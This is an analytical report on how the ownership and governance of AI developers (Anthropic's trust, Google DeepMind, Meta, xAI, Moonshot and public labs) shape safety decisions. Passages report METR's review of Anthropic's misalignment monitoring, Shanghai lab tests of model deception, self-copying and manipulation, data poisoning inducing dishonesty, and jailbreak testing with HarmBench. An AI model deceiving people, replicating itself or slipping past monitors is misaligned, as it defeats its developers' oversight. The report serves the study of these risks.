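The time all this would take is uncertain. A board that already agreed with the trustees could probably act within days. Replacing directors would take longer, because the trustees would have to agree on candidates and perhaps wait for employees to vote. The seat stood empty from May until at least late October, which suggests that the trust does not normally fill vacancies quickly. Management could release a model in much less time. The new directors could then withdraw it, but they could not undo any harm it had already caused.

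Shareholders may also be able to override the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" in the original design that let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

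If the failsafe survived the listing and counts the founders' votes, the founders would decide whether anyone could use it. All the other shareholders together have only 49.9% of the votes. If the threshold were 75%, for example, the founders would need

75% − 50.1% = 24.9% of all votes

from other shareholders, or about half of the votes those shareholders hold. Public investors could not abolish the trust on their own, and neither could the founders. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the structure as very difficult because several parties would have to agree.

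### What has Anthropic told investors about profit and mission?

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic reminds investors of its directors' balancing duty and states its public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also includes a separate section on the risks of its governance structure, so investors have been warned that safety might cost money.

But Anthropic's directors have a duty to balance interests, which is weaker than a promise to put the mission first. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they are allowed to give shareholders' financial interests some weight when deciding safety and security issues.

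Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. A prospectus is weak evidence of how a company will behave, because lawyers write it to sell shares and avoid lawsuits. But it affects what shareholders expect, and those who think they bought shares in a normal business will be more surprised and angry when it gives up revenue to reduce a risk.

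Anthropic has made one clear financial sacrifice for its mission. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October the company said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund, which reduces other shareholders' stakes. The fund will donate to charities and may help people harmed by AI, such as workers who have lost their jobs. The commitment suggests that Anthropic will give up some profit for the public good, but compensating people for harm is different from preventing it.

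### From a promise to pause to a comparison with rivals

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when investors valued the company at about $4 billion. The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's progress outran its safeguards. A critic of Anthropic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

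The July 2026 version leaves more room for judgment. It allows managers to justify a model by comparing it with competitors' models, so how much risk Anthropic accepts depends partly on how careless its rivals are.

This looks like mission drift, and competitive pressure probably contributed. But it does not prove that Anthropic's leaders care less about harm than they did in 2023. Even a well-intentioned controller may skip a precaution for fear of losing business to a faster rival. A founder who believed in 2023 that others would follow Anthropic's lead might have changed the policy after seeing that they had not.

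The requirement for the trust's approval is the clearest formal link between the trust and a safety decision. It applies when managers have the most reason to excuse a risk. It is unclear whether the trustees asked for this power in exchange for a looser policy, or whether they have ever refused approval.

### An outside review of the risk report

The trustees can judge a risk report only if it is reliable. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

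METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or its training of the models. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

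The review is good evidence of Anthropic's openness, since a company that wanted only praise would not have shown its critics the withheld examples. It reflects less well on the company's precautions. If the models are safe mostly because their abilities are limited, that safety will shrink as they improve, whatever the charter requires.

METR's findings also expose a weakness in the trust's right of approval. The trustees may see information that the public does not, but if the company's own methods cannot detect a dangerous model, the company's report will not reveal one. The trustees would need independent advice. According to *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, the trust can request an external review of a risk report. It is unclear whether the trust requested METR's review, so we cannot credit the trust with it.

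### The delay to the next model

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make AI more capable.

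Anthropic lost time against its competitors by taking these steps, so they are better evidence of care than a statement of principles. But they may make little difference to the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress rather than a measurement, and it covers only the effect on timing. Six weeks of security work could matter more than the postponement if it stopped someone from stealing the model.

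The delay is also a test of how well Anthropic's documents predict its conduct. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would otherwise wait for the whole industry to act before slowing down. The public-benefit charter and the trust's right to four seats were the same in October and November, so they can't easily explain why Anthropic then acted alone.

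The founders' views are a simpler explanation for the delay. Amodei announced it himself and had already argued publicly for slowing down. The founders' special share also took effect when the company listed in November, which may have made them less afraid of investors' reactions. The trustees or their directors may still have pressed for the delay in private, as OpenAI's safety committee has done.

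### A resignation over safety

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after he left. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

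Hubinger's estimate suggests that people who stayed at the company share much of Coxon's fear. They disagree with Coxon about whether a worried developer should keep building. The trustees can advise on that strategic question but cannot decide it.

One might expect staff who disagree with management to take their case to the trustees, who have no shares to protect. Coxon may have done so and been dissatisfied with the result, or he may have thought that the public would be more useful to him than the trust. Either way, one resignation is weak evidence of how careful the company is, and David Robinson's departure from OpenAI shortly afterwards shows that mission control did not prevent such disputes at either developer.

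Resignations could also weaken one of the checks on management. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. If many of them left Anthropic, the remaining staff would decide any vote on the designated director, and they might be less inclined to support a cautious candidate.

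### Is the trust a safety body?

The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangements are "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". The 2023 account of the original design called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and both descriptions leave open whether the arrangements work.

An older LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, suggested that the unpublished trust agreement might leave the trustees with no real power. The prospectus, a legal document, partly resolves this by confirming their right to choose directors. The post's broader concern is harder to dismiss, because a trust has to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and formal power was not enough for OpenAI's board.

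Mowshowitz raises a different objection, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its membership in late October supports this reading. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. By contrast, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

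People with these backgrounds may be well equipped to notice that a chief executive is hiding something or that a company is ignoring its own rules, but less able to tell whether a test for misalignment would work. This matters less if they have good advisers, and a board of specialists could be worse at standing up to management. But METR's doubts were about the quality of technical evidence, which is where the trustees would most need help.

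The trustees' independence is also uncertain. Frazier described the choice of five trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first ones. Trustees now elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. Kahn reports that in August 2026 one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Whatever Cuéllar's motives were, this is a weakness of the design, because a trustee who hoped for a senior job at the company would have a reason to avoid annoying management.

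### Why the founders make cause hard to infer

The same seven people founded Anthropic, set up its trust and still run much of the company. Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to create a trust and to delay a model, even if the trust has no effect on the delay. Glaeser and Shleifer expected this kind of selection among nonprofits, and it also makes the research on Danish foundations harder to interpret.

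In the precaution example, with $10 billion at stake, a developer buys the precaution if those in control give other people's losses a weight of at least 4/9. The trust would matter if it changed whether their weight reached that threshold.

| Founders' weight | Trustees' weight | Without the trust | With an effective trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Buys it | Buys it |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Refuses | Refuses |
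| 0.3 | 0.6 | Refuses | Buys it |

*Weights invented for illustration.*

The trust changes the outcome only in the last row. If the founders chose trustees who think as they do, such cases will be rare, and Anthropic's record will mostly reflect the founders' opinions. A long run of careful decisions would then be little evidence that the trust works, and a few careless ones would not prove it useless.

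The trust may still be valuable as insurance, because the founders could change their minds or be replaced by people who care less about outsiders. The best evidence of its effect would come from a costly decision on which the founders and trustees openly disagreed, or from how the company behaved after most of the founders had left.

### The first weeks as a listed company

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November, their second day of trading. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held alongside it. The buyers included two of its suppliers, Google, which paid about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which provides computing equipment and paid about $1 billion.

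The money should ease one source of short-term pressure, since Stein's theory predicts that managers act more for the short term when they need to sell new shares soon. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a delay made Anthropic miss such a target, it could lose much more than the sales, even if no shareholder complained.

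By early December Anthropic had been listed for little more than two weeks. Its founders had just secured control, and according to Zinner's early account, its shares had mostly traded above the offer price. Listed coal mines became more dangerous mainly when prices fell and managers had to explain poor results. Anthropic has not yet had to choose between a precaution and a revenue target while its shareholders were losing money.

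## How do ordinary investor-owned AI developers handle risk?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's records are hard to judge without a comparison group, because developers with no foundation or trust above them might behave similarly. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Moonshot are four such developers, and they have handled risk quite differently from one another. Google tests its models for dangerous capabilities but has reduced DeepMind's independence. Meta spent years giving away models that it could not take back. xAI dropped its public-benefit status after about a year and published its safety rules late. Moonshot, a private Chinese company, deliberately made one of its models worse at hacking.

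### Google DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

DeepMind's founders wanted protection like that of a trust or foundation. Before Google bought their London laboratory in 2014, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google's summary of an investigation by the magazine *1843*. The agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. The board's membership was secret, though all three founders were rumoured to sit on it.

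DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence, proposing a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board may give good advice, but most of its members work for the company whose products they might have to delay.

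In August 2026 Google tightened its control over DeepMind. Co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and the new head of daily operations reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The South Korean news site iNews24, citing Reuters, reported that Google was also absorbing DeepMind's non-technical support units.

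Later that month, news emerged that Google would move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which is closer to the company's lobbying. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team assesses whether Google's Gemini models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, according to Darth Sahara's article on a Russian technology site, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

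The move might make it easier for the safety team to hold up a launch, which may be awkward when the team reports to the people building the model. But lobbyists also want good news about the company's models, and a team in another part of the company may hear about problems later. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger.

When OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control, two attorneys general intervened. No charity controlled DeepMind, so Google could reorganise it without involving attorneys general. A lab inside an ordinary company stays independent only as long as senior managers want it to, unless a contract protects its independence.

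Google DeepMind has nevertheless adopted many of the same precautions as the mission-controlled developers. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, defines the levels of capability, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, at which a model would need extra protection. The company has been less consistent about publishing test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). By November 2025, it had published a separate report on how Gemini 3 Pro performed under the framework.

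### Meta's open models

Meta and Alphabet are both listed companies that earn their money mainly from advertising, and founders hold most of the votes in both. But for several years Meta published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its main models, while Google kept those of its best models private. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it and remove its safeguards, so the developer cannot withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

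Publishing weights also has benefits, because outside researchers can study the model and smaller companies can build on it. Meta had a commercial reason to publish them as well. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024) argues that a company that releases open models gets free improvements from outside developers, who can also build on its software more easily.

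Meta has since become more cautious about this, at least on paper. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commits it to withholding high-risk models, and to stopping development of any model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe, until it has reduced the risk. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He controlled the company before and after this change, so the ownership structure cannot explain it. He may have become more worried about the risks, or he may have wanted to keep valuable technology from competitors.

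### xAI's brief time as a benefit corporation

xAI registered as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the following month. Its stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment. It ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, but still described itself to a court as a benefit corporation a year later, while suing OpenAI. The change became widely known only in August 2025. The false description may have been a lawyer's mistake, but it suggests that hardly anyone was relying on the charter to hold xAI to account.

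xAI's safety documents arrived late. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, a deadline it missed, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). The final version, the *Risk Management Framework*, came out in August. So did the model card for Grok 4, which xAI had released in July.

The framework's contents matter as well as its date. One of its limits allowed xAI to release a model that was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a standard honesty test. A checklist that recorded only whether a developer had a framework would give xAI credit despite that limit.

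When xAI joined SpaceX, its finances changed but Musk stayed in control. xAI now belongs to a company with large sales of its own and much more to lose in a lawsuit. In Shavell's theory, having more to lose can encourage care.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept most of the improvement:

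(81 − 33) / (90.5 − 33) = 83%

The precaution therefore reduced the model's performance somewhat, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could then try to train the missing knowledge back in. Still, removing material before training suits an open model better than most safeguards do, because users who run the model on their own computers can switch off a filter more easily than they can restore something the model never learned.

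Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test whose results developers normally advertise, even though it had no trust or public-benefit charter requiring it to. It may have done so to prevent harm, reassure foreign customers or avoid trouble with governments.

### What else differs between these companies?

| Developer | Control | Main funding | A precaution | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the votes | Advertising | Tests for dangerous capabilities under a published framework | Published one model's safety results late |
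| Meta | Zuckerberg | Advertising | Framework allows it to withhold or stop a model | Published weights that it cannot recall |
| xAI | Musk | SpaceX's sales and investors | Published framework | Framework was late and had a weak limit on dishonesty |
| Moonshot | Private company | Investors and sales | Removed cyberattack material before training | Published weights that others can retrain |

Founder control cannot explain the differences between the first three, because they all have it. Common Wealth calculates that at the end of 2023, Alphabet's founders held 51.5% of the votes through a class of shares that made up only 7% of the company. This kind of control protects managers from the short-term pressure described in Stein's theory, but it also makes a company's conduct depend on what one or two people believe. Founder-controlled companies should therefore vary more in how carefully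 they handle risk, without necessarily being more or less careful overall.

Money and voting control evidently did not remove the pressure on Google to compete, although revenue from another business might make it easier to delay a release. Google has the money to wait, since it planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still unreleased in August, two months after the planned launch. But nobody has shown that safety caused the delay, and Google responded by reorganising DeepMind to move faster. Sergey Brin, one of the founders whose votes protect Google from impatient shareholders, had been urging its developers since April to catch up with competitors, iNews24 reports.

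Legal exposure and reputation could matter more at a large consumer company. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta rules document had allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after the reporter asked about them. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that press attention reduces injuries at listed companies, but it is little evidence about rare disasters.

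Competition may have caused the largest change in how these companies release models. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says AI companies were fairly cautious about new releases until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers embraced ChatGPT. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

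A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time, while shareholders owned Google, which was more cautious. Google may have held back more to protect its reputation and search business than to protect the public, so the episode does not prove that listed companies care more about safety. Still, someone judging by legal form would have expected Google to move first, and OpenAI did.

### How cloud companies influence developers they do not own

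Google, Microsoft and Amazon influence other developers as well as their own laboratories. Common Wealth reports that they supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. They also controlled about 65% of the world market for cloud computing, which lets customers rent processing power.

A cloud company can invest in an AI developer partly with credit that must be spent on the cloud company's computers. Microsoft did this with OpenAI from 2019. Even when the investment is in cash, much of the money may return to the investor as payment for computing. The developer adapts its systems to one supplier, and leaving becomes expensive. The investor may also get early access to the developer's technology. Microsoft had access to the technology behind ChatGPT months before its release, according to Common Wealth.

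Computing contracts can also make caution more expensive. Suppose a developer wants to delay a model by a month for more tests and would lose $1.5 billion in sales. If it could rent $0.5 billion less computing that month, the delay would cost it

$1.5 billion − $0.5 billion = $1 billion

If the developer's contract requires it to pay for the computing anyway, the delay costs the full $1.5 billion. These figures are invented, but they show how a contract can pressure a developer to hurry even if the supplier never asks it to. A contract that ties funding to revenue targets, like Google's with Anthropic, adds to the pressure.

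There is less evidence that cloud companies deliberately use this influence to affect particular releases. Common Wealth claims that OpenAI released ChatGPT after Microsoft pushed it to stop work on more advanced models and build a product from an existing one. *Book review* gives a different reason, a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Both could be true, but because the accounts differ, ChatGPT's release is a poor test of an investor's power over release dates.

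A cloud company could also use its influence to demand more care, since a disaster at a developer it funds might damage its own reputation. But it has limited legal reason to do so, because shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. A minority investor usually stands to lose its stake and future business, not the full cost of the harm.

A public-benefit charter doesn't remove this dependence. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research. Nolan reports that Dean said working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. But Alphabet is a founding investor in the new company and will supply its cloud computing.

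### What do listed companies tell investors about AI risk?

Companies listed in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual report called a 10-K. False or incomplete statements can lead to fines, lawsuits or criminal charges. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports, from over 7,000 companies, for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022.

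The disclosures were usually short, averaging 2.7 sentences on AI risk per company in 2024. Many companies may have added them because regulators had started to punish misleading claims about AI, or because competitors had added them. About 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

The researchers read 444 sentences from the AI risk disclosures of 50 companies: the 10 largest American technology companies (including Alphabet and Meta), 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI risk for the first time without describing AI as part of their business.

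| Type of risk | Largest technology companies | Random companies | First-time disclosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, such as new regulations | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Competitive, such as falling behind | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Reputational | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Societal, such as misuse or discrimination | 8 | 4 | 3 |

*Average number of sentences per report. A sentence can count under more than one type.*

The technology companies wrote roughly twice as much as the randomly selected ones, but in both groups only about a fifth of it concerned harm to society. None of the 50 companies disclosed a risk from dangerous capabilities in AI systems, even though Google and Meta had published frameworks for dealing with such capabilities by early 2025.

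Much of the language was also too general to be useful. Meta warned of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and said it might have no control over how third parties used the technology. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the largest technology companies often blamed societal risks on other people's misuse and rarely acknowledged their own part in creating them. However, they studied a small sample and did not systematically measure how vague the wording was.

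These omissions are partly due to legal requirements, under which a 10-K covers risks to the company and its shares, not risks to everyone else. The developer in the earlier precaution example would have to tell investors about the danger to its own $10 billion, but not about the other $90 billion unless that also threatened the business. Fear of lawsuits may discourage it from disclosing more than it has to.

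The study cannot show whether listed companies reveal more than private ones, because private companies like Moonshot do not normally file these reports. It does show that being listed has not by itself led companies to publish safety records as specific as those mine owners must give investors. Tighter rules might help, but the evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. Companies wrote more about cyber risks after American regulators issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved.

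## How do state-owned, state-funded and charity-funded AI developers handle risk?

Governments and charities fund a few AI developers that have no private investors to please. Some of them publish far more about their training data than the leading companies do, but they have published less about whether their own models are dangerous. Most of their models are too weak to show whether these developers would hold back a dangerous one. Moonshot, by contrast, depends on private investors and still weakened its own model's hacking skills.

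Governments also influence developers they do not own. In 2026 the US government penalised Anthropic for limiting the military's use of its models, then persuaded Anthropic and five other companies to promise to hire outside safety auditors.

### Who pays, and who can intervene?

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build the Apertus language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to Swisscom (2025), CSCS and the ETH Board, which supervises the universities, fund the project. Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, also contributes. The ETH Board could presumably cut off the project's funding, but nobody can take back a version that people have already downloaded.

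The project is small by commercial standards. CSCS provided more than 10 million hours on its GPUs, the chips used to train AI. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would be worth $25 million, or about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power every 15 hours.

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is the most public, in Bozeman's sense, of the four developers because the emirate's government owns it, funds it and supervises its managers. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that builds models and tests other developers' models.

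The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models, comes closest to the pure nonprofit in Glaeser and Shleifer's theory because it has no investors. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia together pledged $152 million for its work on open models, adding government and corporate money to its charitable funding.

| Developer | Main funding | Who can intervene | Published about training | Published tests for dangerous capabilities |
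|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public bodies | The universities, CSCS and the ETH Board | Data, code and intermediate versions | Manual tests before release |
| Ai2 | Paul Allen's estate, US government and Nvidia* | Its management and board* | Data, code and intermediate versions | — |
| TII | Government of Abu Dhabi* | Its management and a government council* | Part of the data | — |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | — | — | Detailed tests, in 2026 all on other developers' models |

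*An asterisk marks the position as of 2025. A dash marks a point not established.*

### Does openness about data go with testing for danger?

A developer can publish its training data without testing its model for dangerous capabilities, or the reverse, and the two practices protect different people. Open data lets writers check whether the developer used their work and lets researchers look for private information or bias. Testing shows whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

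*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained only on openly available data. The team left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to copy them, and also removed those sites from older copies of the web. They released the training code and intermediate versions of the models so that outsiders can audit each stage.

The team took particular care to stop the models from reciting other people's writing. During training, the models skipped some words in each passage, which makes long passages hard to memorise. To check that this worked, the team planted extracts from books in the training data, some up to 128 times, then tested whether the models could continue them. The models closely reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 extracts, all from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, that also appear widely online.

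The tests for dangerous capabilities were much less extensive. Because users can strip the safeguards from an open model, the team tested Apertus with its refusals bypassed. They first asked it how to make chemical, biological and similar weapons from household materials. The model produced fragments that might worry a layperson, but nothing more useful than what people can quickly find elsewhere. The testers then described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked what the results would be. The model did not identify any of the procedures as useful for weapons.

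Hernández-Cano and colleagues concluded that their findings did not justify delaying the release. That may well be right for a model of this ability, but they give no scores for these tests, so outsiders cannot compare the results with those of other models. They also chose not to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They argued that whoever deploys the model must add that protection. This is a reasonable division of labour if deployers do the work, but the developer cannot make them do it.

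Ai2 is similarly open about how it trains its models, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues name it as one of the few developers that release more than weights. Its best-known safety work concerns refusals rather than dangerous capabilities. For example, it released WildGuard, a free tool that detects harmful requests and answers.

TII has been less open. In 2023 it published about 600 billion of the roughly 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training collection. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and 15 other organisations promised to publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. METR's list of 12 companies with frameworks at the end of that year included G42, an investor-backed Abu Dhabi developer with close ties to the same government, but not TII.

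The Shanghai laboratory has published the most about dangerous capabilities. It wrote a framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning of them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the first set of tests, which covered seven areas. Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests.

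The laboratory updated five of the seven areas in February 2026, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion between AI agents. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could carry out cyberattacks, manipulate opinions, deceive people, copy themselves to other machines or develop unsafe habits while improving themselves. In the deception tests, models became dishonest about unrelated subjects when just 1% to 5% of their training data was flawed. One remedy they tried made models' opinions shift up to 62% less under persuasion, but reminding AI agents to be safe gave only superficial protection.

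All 13 models in that update came from other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Alibaba. The laboratory was evaluating them, much as METR does, so the report is weak evidence of how carefully the laboratory treats its own models. It also suggests that a government can support safety by paying someone to test the most powerful models, without owning their developers.

Among these four developers, the two most open about data have not published the most about dangerous capabilities. The leading companies also test for such capabilities while keeping their training data secret. Four developers are too few to establish a general pattern, but open data is probably not a reliable sign of overall caution.

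### Why is it hard to compare them with frontier companies?

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The Apertus team did not face that choice, so its record doesn't show whether it would hold back a dangerous model.

Suppose a frontier company and a public laboratory each make ten models, and both delay any model that passes a certain level of danger. Three of the company's models pass it, and none of the laboratory's do. The company will have delayed 30% of its models and the laboratory 0%, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the company is more careful, when the two are equally careful. A reader who compared their safety records could make the opposite mistake, since the laboratory's record will be cleaner only because its models could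 do less harm.

One rough measure of how far behind these models are is the amount of computing used to train them, which is about six operations for each parameter (adjustable number in the model) and each token of training data. For the larger version of Apertus, this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess that risk. Apertus used about 63% of that amount. Falcon 180B, TII's largest model, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 38% of the threshold. Training compute is an imperfect guide to danger because training methods keep improving, but neither model used close to as much as the largest commercial ones.

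When the Apertus team released version 1.5 in July 2026, Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, said the project was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). The new version can work with images and audio and is better at reasoning and using tools. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times but that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive.

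A fairer comparison would use commercial models of similar size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, on the two Apertus models and 18 other open models. Several of those 18 also came from public or charitable projects, so the results can be grouped by type of funder.

| Model | Main backer | Harmful answers to direct requests | Harmful answers after jailbreaks |
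|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi government | 3% | 8% |
| EuroLLM 22B | European Union | 5% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 | 10% | 25% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public bodies | 10% | 36% |
| Teuken 7B | German government | 53% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 25% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29% | 54% |

Most of the publicly and charitably funded models in the table refused direct requests more often than the commercial ones. But the worst result on direct requests came from a publicly funded model, and Alibaba's model resisted jailbreaks better than those from Switzerland and Ai2. Scores vary so much within each group that funding would be a poor predictor of a model's score.

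The test also measures only refusals, not whether a harmful answer would help anyone do harm. Good scores are less reassuring for an open model than for one that stays on its developer's computers.

Open models with low ability can also do harm. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should set stricter limits before releasing weights, because they cannot monitor or recall a model afterwards. They point out that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. More criminals can use a small model, though it gives each of them less help.

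Concordia AI wrote this framework with Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open models, as a companion to the one from the Shanghai laboratory. Z.ai has a commercial interest in rules that allow such releases, and the framework discusses the benefits of open models at length, including that they let outsiders check a developer's claims. Still, it recommends a larger margin of safety for open models.

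### A proposed "gradient of publicness"

Some campaigners want public AI to become much more capable. In May 2025 reframetech, a German project on technology and society, introduced a white paper that proposes public computing centres, public datasets and long-term funding for open models. The paper's main goal is to ensure that at least one fully open model is always about as capable as the best commercial systems.

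The white paper also proposes a "gradient of publicness" that would place each AI project on a scale from fully private to fully public. According to reframetech's *Who Shapes AI* (2025), a project's position depends on who can use it, how open it is, how well its goals match the public's and how it is governed. Bozeman's account of organisations likewise treats publicness as a matter of degree. The scale could help a government decide what to require in return for funding a model, such as open data, public access or seats on the board.

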